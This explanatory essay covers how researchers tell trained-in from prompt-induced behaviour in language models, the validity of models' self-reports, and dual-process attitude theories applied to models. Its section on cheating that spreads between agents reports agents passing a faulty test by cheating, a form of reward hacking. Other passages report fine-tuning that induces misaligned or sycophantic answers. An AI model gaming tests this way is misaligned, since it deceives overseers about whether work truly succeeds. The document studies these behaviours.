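# Trained-in and prompt-induced behaviour in language models, and what self-reports reveal of each

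## Weights, context and how to tell which produces a behaviour

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the program again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a chatbot's reply. Each run has two inputs, the weights and the context. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is all the text the model has when it answers: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), earlier turns, documents, and the model's own words so far.

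A language model can be written as a probability distribution p(y | x, θ), where y is the reply, x the context and θ the weights. Both x and θ contribute when a chatbot flatters a user or cheats on a programming test. Predicting its behaviour in next week's conversations, where x will be different, requires knowing what each contributed. Asking the model would be the easiest way to find out, but its answer is also sampled from p(y | x, θ), so it can be affected by the same influences as the behaviour it describes. Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem with people, whose stated attitudes and quick reactions often differ.

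### What training puts into the weights

Developers train the weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token in a body of text, mostly from the web, that can run to tens of trillions of tokens (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025, *TuCo*). The model learns grammar, facts, and the associations and habits of a great many writers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations with a polite assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, people or another program rate them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored well. This can also produce tendencies that nobody asked for, such as a habit of agreeing if raters favour agreement.

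All of these stages change the same weights, and nothing in the finished weights marks which stage a tendency came from. Nuti and colleagues partly separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. They feed the same input to a given layer of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, then subtract the pretrained output from the fine-tuned one. The difference is what fine-tuning contributes at that layer. Increasing this component by 25% in the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The component was also much smaller, relative to the pretrained part, on ordinary web text than on chat, so how much fine-tuning contributes to a given reply depends on the context.

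Text in the context establishes where a model is in one particular text, while fine-tuning on the same text changes what sort of text the model predicts in general. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) illustrates this with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. When the list is in the context, the model assigns a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, though it picks up the counting pattern once a sequence is under way.

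### Self-reports and the coefficient r

A self-report is a statement by a model or person about how they tend to act, what they value or what influenced them, such as "I rarely drop a correct answer because a user objects". To check self-reports, researchers measure the behaviour separately and calculate how closely the two are related. They usually use the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1.

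Suppose five models rate how readily they give in to a user who disagrees, and their ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In tests they give in 20, 10, 40, 30 and 50% of the time. To calculate the correlation, r, we subtract the average rating (3) from each model's rating and the average rate (30) from its rate, multiply the two differences, and add up the products, which gives 80. The squared differences add up to 10 for the ratings and 1,000 for the rates. We then divide 80 by the square root of 10 × 1,000, which is 100, so r is 0.8, a strong relation. With no relation r would be near 0, and it would be negative if the models that claimed to be firmest gave in most.

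Adding 40 points to every rate in the example leaves r at 0.8. The coefficient measures whether higher self-reports go with higher rates of the behaviour, so self-reports can be badly wrong about how often something happens and still correlate with it. As a guide to what counts as a large correlation, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites human studies in which broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while stated intentions to do a specific thing reach about 0.47.

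### Four tests

Every reply depends on both the weights and the context, since even an empty prompt is a context. We therefore can't separate training from prompting by asking which one produced a reply, but we can ask what stays the same when only the context changes and what differs when only the weights change. Here, trained-in behaviour means a tendency that persists when the context changes or is removed, because it is encoded in the weights. Prompt-induced behaviour appears when particular text is in the context and stops when that text is removed.

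The simplest test is to remove the suspect text and run the request again. This usually requires a new conversation, because the model's earlier replies may carry the text's influence forward after it is deleted. The test also needs many runs, because software picks tokens partly at random, so one reply with the text and one without can differ by chance. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, drew 100 replies from each of 12 models to each of 10 prompts, and found that differences between repeats of the same prompt to the same model accounted for 10 to 34% of the total variation.

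The next test is to reword the text. If a behaviour follows the meaning of an instruction, a paraphrase should produce it too. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on a phrase or the layout. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that the variants hold constant the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring, because otherwise the comparison is between two different tests. Wording can matter even when the task is the same. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. Both kinds engaged some of the same internal components, but to different degrees, and the degree helped explain how well the model performed.

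A third test keeps the suspect text unchanged and varies everything around it, for example by using another system prompt, discussing a different topic beforehand or adding typing errors. Behaviour that comes from the weights should mostly persist. Kocielnik and colleagues measured this kind of persistence as part of a larger experiment on self-reports, comparing conversations with and without an earlier questionnaire. Stereotyped word-sorting correlated almost perfectly between the two conditions (r = 0.98), while giving in to others' opinions showed essentially no correlation (r = −0.02).

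A harsher test adds text that pushes against the behaviour. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave three open models 11 personas, including a sarcastic one and a malevolent one, through either a system prompt or fine-tuning. They then added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and had a classifier guess the persona from the reply. Personas from the system prompt often collapsed into the standard helpful assistant, while the fine-tuned ones held up best on average. In another trial, the original model wrote the opening reply and the fine-tuned model continued from it. The classifier scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models, where 1 is perfect. The models were small, with fewer than 10 billion weights each, and a classifier measures persona only roughly, but the fine-tuned personas clearly held up better than the prompted ones.

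Unlike these three tests, which keep the weights fixed, the last one keeps the context fixed by comparing the model's answers to identical questions before and after fine-tuning. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers about choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding. They then asked about equality between men and women. The share of answers that a judging model found objectionable rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. Because the questions were the same, the weights must account for the rise. This comparison alone cannot show whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, so Bakman and colleagues ran a control on an existing public dataset. They fine-tuned on 391 selected examples of picking one option over others and,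 separately, on 391 random examples. The selected examples led to worse answers on questions about fairness between groups than the random ones did.

Outsiders can seldom run this last test on commercial models because companies keep earlier versions private. Instead, they compare models from different companies. This comparison is less precise because, as Haase and colleagues point out, a difference between two commercial services combines the effects of architecture and training with those of each provider's default settings.

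### A worked example

This hypothetical example compares two models on one behaviour, abandoning a correct answer, under two prompts. The user asks the model to check its answer in the neutral prompt and insists that the answer is wrong in the pressure prompt.

| | Neutral prompt | Pressure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 25% | 95% | 60% |
| Average | 22.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

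The model effect is the difference between the row averages, 20 points. The context effect is the difference between the column averages, 55 points. If the two effects simply added together, the rate for model B under pressure would be the overall average plus half of each effect, or 50 + 10 + 27.5 = 87.5%. The actual rate is 95%, and the extra 7.5 points are the interaction in that cell. Each of the other cells is also 7.5 points above or below its predicted value. The interaction is easier to see in the effect of pressure on each model, which adds 40 points to model A and 70 to model B, a gap of 30.

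Squaring and averaging the deviations gives shares of the variation among the four cells: about 83% for context, 11% for model and 6% for interaction. It would be easy to conclude that the behaviour is prompt-induced and leave it there. But both models had the same words in front of them. If B moves 30 points further than A, the reason has to be in the weights. The pressure triggers the behaviour, and training has set how far each model gives way. (The gap is not a trick of percentages, either. Pressure multiplies the odds of giving in by 6 for A and by 57 for B.)

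A tester who used only the neutral prompt would have missed this. With 100 conversations per model, the 5-point gap under that prompt has a standard error of about 6, so the two models would have looked equal. The shares also depend on how strong the pressure is. Gentler pressure would shrink the context effect and make the model effect look larger.

Haase and colleagues did this arithmetic on real replies, with the same formula for the interaction. The task was to think of uses for a plastic bottle. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of model explained 41% of the variation, the prompt 36%, the interaction 12% and chance the remaining 11%. For the number of ideas, the model explained 51% and the prompt only 4%. The prompt's share can therefore differ greatly between two measures of the same replies. Interactions can also be larger than both main effects. *Knowledge without Wisdom*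 (2026) analysed the errors of models that scored classroom transcripts. The model had a median share of 7% and the prompt 2%, while particular combinations of model, prompt, scoring item and transcript had larger shares.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The clearest recent case of prompt-induced behaviour comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each agent was a model that used tools to work on a programming problem, and its weights did not change during the experiments. One of the visible tests for each problem was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told the agent to report a task it could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

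Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

After the first problem, agents got a second one with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those whose first record had shown an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The cheat was no longer in the record, but it was still earlier in the context. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the comparison group's 32%, so almost all of the influence came from the earlier conversation's text.

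Vaid also edited the record while leaving the cheating code unchanged. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only 1 cheat in 172, and 59 of the 172 agents who then had the cheat in view still cheated. The record may influence agents by showing what the team tolerates, or by giving them working code for a test that honest code cannot pass. The effect of the audit note supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second. Probably both are true. In their written reasoning, the agents often cited the acceptance as their reason, but Vaid trusts the label experiments more because a model's written reasoning can omit what actually influenced it.

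The effect of training shows here too, in how differently the models responded to a cheat in the record. Adding a single accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The rate for gpt-4.1 jumped from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5, with a cheat in view, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is the interaction from the worked example in real data, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that another team found an earlier Claude copied more readily than an OpenAI model. Gpt-5.6-luna cheated only 7% of the time when working alone. Its starting rate of 44% was caused by a single line, found only in the teams' instructions, telling agents that a submission counts as accepted once it passes the tests they can see. Of the single agents given that line and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4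 of 68 team agents without the line. An experimenter who assumed the team instructions were neutral would have attributed those cheats to the weights.

Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. It is not known how often a first cheat arises in ordinary use.

### Training that shows only in some contexts

The definitions above sort behaviour by whether it outlasts a change of context, but training can also install behaviour that does not. Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned models on advice to share research data. The models then gave bad advice about the private data of app users, and the rate of objectionable answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. On a general test for misaligned answers, none of the fine-tuned models exceeded 2%. Because the behaviour disappears when the topic changes, it looks as if the question induced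 it, and only a comparison with the earlier weights shows that training did. Rewording the questions lowered the rates somewhat, but they stayed well above their starting levels, so shared vocabulary was not the main cause. Placing a few good answers from the same domain in the context removed the behaviour almost completely in most models.

The trigger can be something few people would think to vary. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait, such as an obsession with cats, from fine-tuning on number sequences written by another model with that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned with a stock system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant.") did not show the trait when tested without it.

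Such cases are better described as "trained-in but conditional" than as just "trained-in". A test that removes context can show that the behaviour needed some of that text, but not that training played no part.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation goes the other way: it takes the effect of a prompt and trains it into the weights. Askell and colleagues introduced it with a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The training minimises

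L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training runs the original model with the prompt and the new model without it, then adjusts the new model until its predictions match the original's. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) applies the same idea to tasks that the model works through step by step. The model first answers with full instructions and a scratch pad for its reasoning. The method then fine-tunes the same model to give only the final answer from the question alone.

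On many of their measures, Askell and colleagues found the distilled model about as good as the prompted one. Human raters preferred the prompted version only 53% of the time. By the removal test, the prompted model's politeness is prompt-induced, while the distilled model's nearly identical politeness is trained-in. These labels identify where the cause of a behaviour currently lies, but describe little of the behaviour itself. A reader given only the replies could hardly tell which model had written them.

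### The same directions inside the model

A prompt and a fine-tune that produce the same replies might do so through the same internal mechanism. At any point in its computation, a model's state is a long list of numbers, called activations, and a change in that state has a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. In their work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for directions that correspond to character traits. According to Maiya and colleagues, the method derives a direction from the activations that a description of a trait produces, then uses it to monitor or steer that trait during fine-tuning and in conversation.

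*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) compares changing a model's weights with putting examples in its context, using simple tasks such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and doubling numbers. With no examples, a small Qwen model scored between 0 and 3% on each task. With 16 examples in the context, it averaged 89%. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same 16 examples gave 87%, and context distillation gave 88%, both with only the question in the prompt. The fine-tuned models gave the same output as the prompted one on 81 to 83% of items. Fine-tuning and in-context examples also shifted the model's internal state in similar directions. By the last layer, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was between 0.72 and 0.82, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

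Skianis and Likas concede that this resemblance alone is weak evidence, because any two accurate methods must end near the same answer. Their main experiment provides stronger evidence. They gave frontier models direct access to the small model's weights and told them to make it perform the task without further training. In 89 of 138 annotated runs, the editing model's main strategy was to inject into the weights the same shift that examples in the prompt produce. Claude Fable 5.1's edits typically changed 0.002% of the weights, and its completed edits reached 88% accuracy.

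Bakman and colleagues have causal evidence for more consequential behaviour. They computed the average shift that fine-tuning had caused in the model's activations on the training questions, then added that shift to the original model's activations without changing its weights. The original model then gave objectionable answers far more often than it did with a random shift. In Vaid's experiments, the influence came from the context. A probe inside the open model Llama-3.1-8B, built to detect a statement that cheating was allowed, read 0 for an agent working alone, 1 for an agent with explicit permission and 0.49 for an agent with an accepted cheat in its record. It read 0.35 when the same cheat had no label, but the uncertainty range of that reading overlaps with that of the 0.49 reading.

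The model's state before fine-tuning also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations that particular questions produced in a model before narrow fine-tuning on bad data. They could use these activations to predict how well the model would answer the same questions afterwards. So measuring a model's activations along a direction does not by itself show whether a prompt or fine-tuning produced them, and the counterfactual tests are still necessary.

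### The two routes do not generalise alike

Despite this overlap, a model can use the same information differently depending on whether it is in the context or in the weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in context or through fine-tuning. Some of these facts described fictional celebrities, always with the name before the description. The model could name the celebrity from the description nearly perfectly when the facts were in its context, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning on them. It also handled simple syllogisms better in context, though some harder inferences were difficult either way. The weakness of fine-tuning was partly due to the training data. When the researchers had a model write out the inferences in context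 and added them to the training set, fine-tuning matched in-context learning and sometimes surpassed it.

Many other comparisons are hard to interpret. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists studies that fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, or that compared small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones. Neither fine-tuning nor in-context learning is better in every case. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) derives an upper limit on the gains from each. The limit for fine-tuning depends on how much information the change to the weights can store, and the limit for in-context learning depends on how much the examples that fit in the window reveal about the question.

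Either trained-in or prompted behaviour can be the more robust. The fine-tuned personas of Maiya and colleagues outlasted the prompted ones, but in the word tasks of Skianis and Likas, prompting held up better. When the question came in an unfamiliar format, the model with examples in its context still scored 89%, compared with 48% for a lightly fine-tuned model and 13% for one with directly edited weights. The personas were trained on thousands of varied transcripts, while the word tasks used 16 examples in a single format, which probably explains most of the difference. When the editing models could account for the test's four wordings, average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%.

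A habit trained into the weights may therefore show up under one kind of question and not another. This also applies when the model is asked what habits it has, and researchers have since fine-tuned models specifically to ask them that question.

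## Dual-process theories of attitudes and their fit to language models

People's tendencies can also show up on one kind of question and not another. Someone may write on a questionnaire that they have nothing against old people, yet sort pleasant words more slowly when the words appear beside old faces. Psychologists explain such mismatches in two broad ways. Dual-process theories attribute the quick reaction to an associative process, which links things that have occurred together, and the considered statement to a propositional process, which works with statements that can be true or false. Single-process theories attribute both responses to the same kind of process, and hold that they differ because it operates under different conditions in the two measures.

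One way to apply dual-process theories to language models is to match associations with the weights and propositions with the prompt. How well this works depends on the details of the theories, which differ more than their shared label suggests.

### Traces of past experience

Greenwald and Banaji (1995) helped establish the term *implicit attitude* in *Implicit Social Cognition*. In psychology, an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable disposition towards a person, place or policy. Greenwald and Banaji found 47 studies that measured attitudes in the 1989 issues of four social psychology journals. All 47 asked people directly, and only 6 also used an indirect measure, which does not alert people to the attitude under study. Relying on direct questions assumes that people know their own attitudes. Greenwald and Banaji dropped that assumption and defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively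 unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that lead to favourable or unfavourable feelings, thoughts or actions.

The idea came from research on memory. People who have casually seen a list of words later complete word fragments with words from that list more often than with other equally likely words, even when they can hardly recall the list. Greenwald and Banaji found the same pattern in social judgements. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, a teacher acted warmly for some viewers and coldly for others. Viewers of the cold version thought worse of his accent, mannerisms and looks, which were the same in both versions. They believed that these features had made him less likeable, when in fact his coldness had made the features seem worse. In another study, people who answered the telephone on a sunny day rated their lives higher than people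 who answered on a rainy one, but not if the interviewer had first asked about the weather.

For Greenwald and Banaji, the telling sign of an implicit effect is that it weakens when people notice its source, as it did in the weather study. Their definition does not require an implicit attitude to conflict with a stated one, though such a conflict is more striking.

### One attitude or two

Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler (2000), in *A Model of Dual Attitudes*, proposed that a new attitude can override an old one and leave it in place, so that a person has two evaluations of the same thing. Most earlier theories had assumed that the new attitude replaces the old. In the dual model, the old evaluation comes to mind automatically, while retrieving the new one takes mental capacity. Someone who grew up distrusting a group might sincerely reject that view as an adult and still react with distrust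 when tired or in a hurry. If the model is right, studies that relied on questionnaires may have overestimated how easily attitudes change.

In Russell Fazio's MODE model, short for "motivation and opportunity as determinants" of how attitudes affect behaviour, a person has a single attitude toward an object. Olson and Fazio (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Measures of Attitudes*, define an attitude as an association in memory between an object and a person's evaluation of it. When the association is strong, seeing the object activates the evaluation automatically, as when a smoker sees a cigarette and craves it. The evaluation then guides behaviour unless the person has both a motive to think further, such as wanting to be accurate or to avoid prejudice, and the opportunity to do so, meaning enough time and mental resources.

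*The MODE model* (Fazio and Olson, 2013) describes an experiment that tested both conditions with two imaginary department stores. Participants read statements about the stores and formed an overall impression of each. One store was better in general but had the worse camera department. Participants then chose where to buy a camera. Relying on their overall attitude would lead them to the better store, while recalling the details would lead them to the one with better cameras. They chose the better camera department more often when they expected to explain their choice in public and had no time limit. When either the motive or the time was missing, they were more likely to choose the store that was better in general.

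Olson and Fazio treat filling in a questionnaire as one more behaviour, subject to the same two conditions. Explicit and implicit measures agree about puppies and cockroaches, where few people have a reason to adjust their answers, but agree much less about race, where many people do. On this view, people may be aware of an attitude that shows up only on an implicit measure. Olson and Fazio cite an experiment in which Jason Nier led some participants to believe that he could detect dishonest answers. Those participants' stated racial attitudes agreed with their implicit scores. This result is hard to reconcile with a definition of implicit attitudes as traces that people cannot identify, and it suggests that at least some of the gap between the measures comes from reluctance to report.

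### From association to stated judgement

Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen's associative-propositional evaluation model (2006) describes in more detail how a reaction becomes a statement. For example, a Dutch employer might hear a job applicant use street slang.

The slang activates associations in the employer's memory. Which ones it activates depends on what is stored there and on the situation, so the same word can have a different effect in a song than in an interview. Together, these associations produce an immediate feeling, here an unpleasant one, whether or not the employer thinks they are accurate.

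The employer then turns the feeling into a proposition, "I dislike this applicant", and checks whether it is consistent with the other propositions they have in mind. Suppose these include "This applicant has done nothing wrong" and "I don't dislike people without a good reason". The three cannot all be true, so the employer has to reject one or find another proposition that removes the conflict, such as "He was rude to the receptionist".

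The employer reports the judgement that results from this check. If the employer accepts "I dislike this applicant", the report is negative. If the employer rejects it, the report is neutral, but the unpleasant feeling may remain, because rejecting a proposition does not deactivate the associations behind it. An implicit measure would then detect the feeling, while an explicit measure would record the neutral judgement.

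Propositions can also influence associations. If the employer's reasoning brings to mind a friend who uses the same slang, that memory activates other associations and can change the feeling. The 2006 model therefore does not require implicit evaluations to change slowly, which matters for the experiments below.

Gawronski and Bodenhausen distinguish the two processes mainly by whether truth applies to them. People judge propositions true or false, whereas associations are only active or inactive. Kruglanski and Dechesne (2006), in *Are Associative and Propositional Processes Qualitatively Distinct*, questioned whether truth applies only to propositions. In another reply, *Associating Versus Proposing or Associating What We Propose*, Albarracín, Hart and McCulloch (2006) argued that propositions are themselves associations in which the order of the elements matters. "The dog chased the cat"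 and "the cat chased the dog" link the same three ideas in different orders. If they are right, the distinction is between two kinds of content, and a single associative process could handle both.

### How fast attitudes change

The theories are easier to tell apart when someone learns something new. If associations build up through repetition, and people replace a proposition as soon as they accept a better one, then implicit evaluations should change slowly with repeated experience and explicit ones quickly through argument. If a single process produces both, there is no obvious reason for them to change at different speeds.

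In *Understanding implicit and explicit attitude change*, Rydell and McConnell (2006) reported five experiments that support the dual-process prediction. Participants formed an attitude to a stranger by reading about things he had done, and later read about behaviour that contradicted it. Explicit attitudes changed quickly and depended on participants' goals while processing the information. Implicit attitudes changed slowly, through repeated pairings of the stranger with good or bad behaviour, and the goals did not affect them. In a further study, Rydell and colleagues (2007) varied how much contradictory information people received. A small amount changed explicit attitudes considerably, while implicit attitudes changed slowly and linearly as the information accumulated.

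A running tally would produce the straight line, with each new item counting for about as much as the last. But implicit preferences can form without a tally. Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006), in *Easier Done Than Undone*, taught people about two imaginary social groups. Simply asking participants to suppose that one group was good and the other bad created an automatic preference, as did detailed learning about the groups. Once the preference existed, neither new suppositions nor new learning readily reversed it, although stated preferences did reverse. This result fits Wilson and colleagues' account, in which an old attitude stays in place, better than it fits slow learning.

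Later experiments did produce quick reversals. Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015) had participants read about a man, Francis West, who broke into his neighbours' homes. Implicit measures showed a negative evaluation of him. Participants then learned that the houses had been on fire and that he had gone in to rescue children. This one fact turned the implicit evaluation positive, and it was still positive three days later. The evaluation did not reverse when participants instead read comparable good news that left the meaning of the break-ins unchanged, or when they had too little attention available to think about the new fact. Jeremy Cone and Ferguson (2015) gave participants 100 descriptions of a stranger's good behaviour, then reversed the resulting implicit evaluation with a single serious revelation about his character.

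These results count heavily against a version of the theory in which implicit evaluations can change only by adding up pairings. The contrary behaviour in the slower experiments was mild, so each item was weak evidence about the man, whereas the fire changed what all the earlier evidence meant. The difference in speed may therefore be due as much to the information as to the process. But explicit attitudes moved faster than implicit ones even when both had the same mild information to work with, which a single-process theory has to explain. All of these attitudes were minutes old and concerned people or groups that participants had never met, so reversing them is weak evidence of how quickly someone could lose an association acquired over a lifetime.

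Some theorists go further and remove associations from the account altogether. De Houwer (2018), in *Propositional models of evaluative conditioning*, uses propositions about how two things are related to explain why people come to like one because it appears alongside another that is pleasant. This effect, called evaluative conditioning, looks like the plainest case of associative learning. Suppose people repeatedly see a skin cream next to pictures of a rash. A bare link between cream and rash should make them dislike the cream, but if they learn a proposition, their liking should depend on whether they think the cream causes the rash or cures it.

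The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum makes a similar argument about implicit bias, concluding that it has the structure of a belief. If a bias were merely an association, one could change it only by presenting one of its elements without the other or by pairing it with something of opposite value, but arguments and inferences can change implicit evaluations too. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, objects that an intervention involving reasoning may still work by changing associations. Byrd argues that strong evidence is incompatible with both purely non-associative views and the traditional view that implicit bias is associative and beyond the reach of reflection. Implicit bias could still be an associative process that reflection can influence, which is roughly Gawronski and Bodenhausen's view.

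### Associations as weights, propositions as prompts

Dual-process theories fit language models in some respects. During pretraining, words that often occur together gradually become more likely continuations of each other, whether or not the text that linked them was true. A sentence in the prompt affects the output immediately. Some dual-process theorists attribute the two processes to two memory systems, one that slowly learns general regularities and one that quickly records single events. A model's weights work much like the first system, and its context works much like the second.

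A prompted persona can also override the standard assistant without replacing it, as one attitude can override another. When the prompted personas of Maiya and colleagues collapsed, the standard assistant reappeared, having been in the weights all along.

People can also acquire reactions that depend on a cue, much like the trained-in but conditional behaviour described earlier. Rydell and Gawronski (2009) showed participants descriptions of a stranger's good and bad behaviour on differently coloured backgrounds. When participants noticed that the colour went with the kind of behaviour, their implicit evaluations of him came to depend on the colour. In a language model, a stock system prompt present during fine-tuning can serve as such a cue.

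The match with learning speed is less secure. Weights change slowly in pretraining because of the method developers use. Other methods, such as Skianis and Likas's direct edits or fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, change them quickly. So a tendency that appeared suddenly could still be in the weights.

The weights hold propositions as well as associations, in the psychologists' sense of those terms. A model with an empty system prompt can state that Paris is the capital of France, and it does not treat that sentence as interchangeable with "France is the capital of Paris". Because the order matters, the statement is a proposition by the definition of Albarracín and colleagues.

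The weights also encode denials of bias. When a commercial chatbot is asked, with nothing else in its context, whether it is prejudiced against immigrants, it will usually say that it is not or that it tries to treat everyone fairly. This answer is trained-in by the removal test and probably comes from fine-tuning, where example conversations and human ratings favour such replies. The Llama 2 experiment by Nuti and colleagues is more direct evidence that fine-tuning shapes stated opinions. The same weights can therefore encode both a stereotype from pretraining and a denial of it from fine-tuning, so a gap between what a model states and how it sorts words does not show that one came from training and the other from the prompt.

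Under Greenwald and Banaji's definition, too, an implicit attitude in a language model could come from either the weights or the context. The traces the definition covers may be decades old, like a childhood prejudice, or minutes old, like a word list seen earlier in the session. In a model, the prejudice would correspond to something in the weights, and the word list would correspond to priming, a change in behaviour caused by earlier text in the context that contains no instruction to make that change.

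### Implicit and explicit attitudes to Straattaal

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tests the dual-process vocabulary by giving people and models closely matched tasks. Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking from Dutch cities that mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Papiamento, Moroccan heritage languages and English. *Doekoe*, for example, means money. Many Dutch people associate Straattaal with young men from migrant families.

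In the human part of the study, 83 participants took an Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task that infers how strongly two concepts are associated from differences in response speed. They also rated Straattaal and Standard Dutch on 100-point scales, including one from "without migration background" to "with migration background". The average IAT score was 0.99, on a scale from −2 to 2 where 0 means no association. On the migration-background scale, participants placed Straattaal 45 points closer to "with migration background" than Standard Dutch. Both measures thus showed a strong association.

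Response speed has no obvious equivalent in a language model, so the implicit measure for models was a word association test. Each of seven models from 2025 received two names, such as Mohamed and Thomas, and a list of Straattaal words and their Standard Dutch equivalents. It had to assign each word to one of the names. The score is the number of stereotypical pairs minus the number of opposite pairs, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, which means more than nine in ten of its pairs were stereotypical. GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05, close to an even split. The models also did the same rating task as the people.

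Changing the prompt changed the scores on the word test. Oldenhof and colleagues told the models to answer as someone who uses Straattaal, told them to answer as someone who does not, or gave no such instruction. Stereotypical scores were lowest for simulated users and highest for simulated non-users. Naming the language varieties and ethnic groups in the prompt added 0.36 to the score. Since the weights were the same throughout, the associations the test picked up depended partly on the context, so a score on an implicit measure does not reflect the weights alone. Gawronski and Bodenhausen would expect the same of people, because their theory holds that the situation affects which associations become active.

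The ratings also changed with the prompt. The published averages imply that, with no instruction, the models rated Straattaal roughly 25 points more negatively than Standard Dutch. They rated it about 36 points more negatively when simulating non-users and about 32 points more positively when simulating users. The average gap across the three conditions is only about 10 points, compared with 44 for the human participants. It is this small because the prompt to simulate users reversed a fairly strong negative attitude, not because the models' attitude was mild.

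In people, the word test appears to measure explicit attitudes indirectly rather than anything automatic. Oldenhof and colleagues had 40 people complete a version of it four times each. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, the person assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every Standard Dutch word to the other name. Naming the categories made no difference to people's scores, presumably because they had already worked out what the categories were. They seem to have applied a rule on purpose. A task can therefore get a deliberate answer even if it does not ask directly about an attitude.

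The models' answers varied more across words and prompts, so the models may not have followed such a rule. That does not make the answers automatic in the psychologists' sense. Automatic reactions in people are fast, take little effort and are hard to control, and researchers can detect them by adding time pressure or distraction. A language model does the same kind of computation for each token whether it is sorting words or rating a dialect. Oldenhof and colleagues also kept reasoning before the answer to a minimum in both tasks, so if ratings counted as explicit because people deliberate over them, the models had little chance to deliberate. Models that write out long reasoning first may come closer to the human contrast between automatic and deliberate responses, but a researcher can turn that reasoning on for either task.

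Oldenhof and colleagues argue that in research on models, the terms *implicit* and *explicit* mostly describe how the model is asked. The word test and the ratings draw on the same weights, so a difference between them may only show that two prompts bring out the same learned associations to different degrees. They point out that the two measures were more closely related in the models than in people. Human IAT scores correlated with ratings of migration background at 0.19, which was not statistically significant. The models' word-test scores correlated with the ratings at 0.58 when the prompt did not name the categories, and at about 0.7 when it did (the paper gives both 0.67 and 0.73).

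The comparison of correlations is weaker support than it looks. The human figure comes from differences among 83 people, most of whom had strong associations, so there was little variation to correlate. The model figure comes from seven models under three instructions, or 21 points at most. Because the instruction to answer as a Straattaal user lowered scores on both tasks, some of the correlation reflects the prompts rather than stable differences between models. The two measures also sometimes disagreed. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.48 on the word test, but its ratings showed no significant difference in migration background between Straattaal and Standard Dutch.

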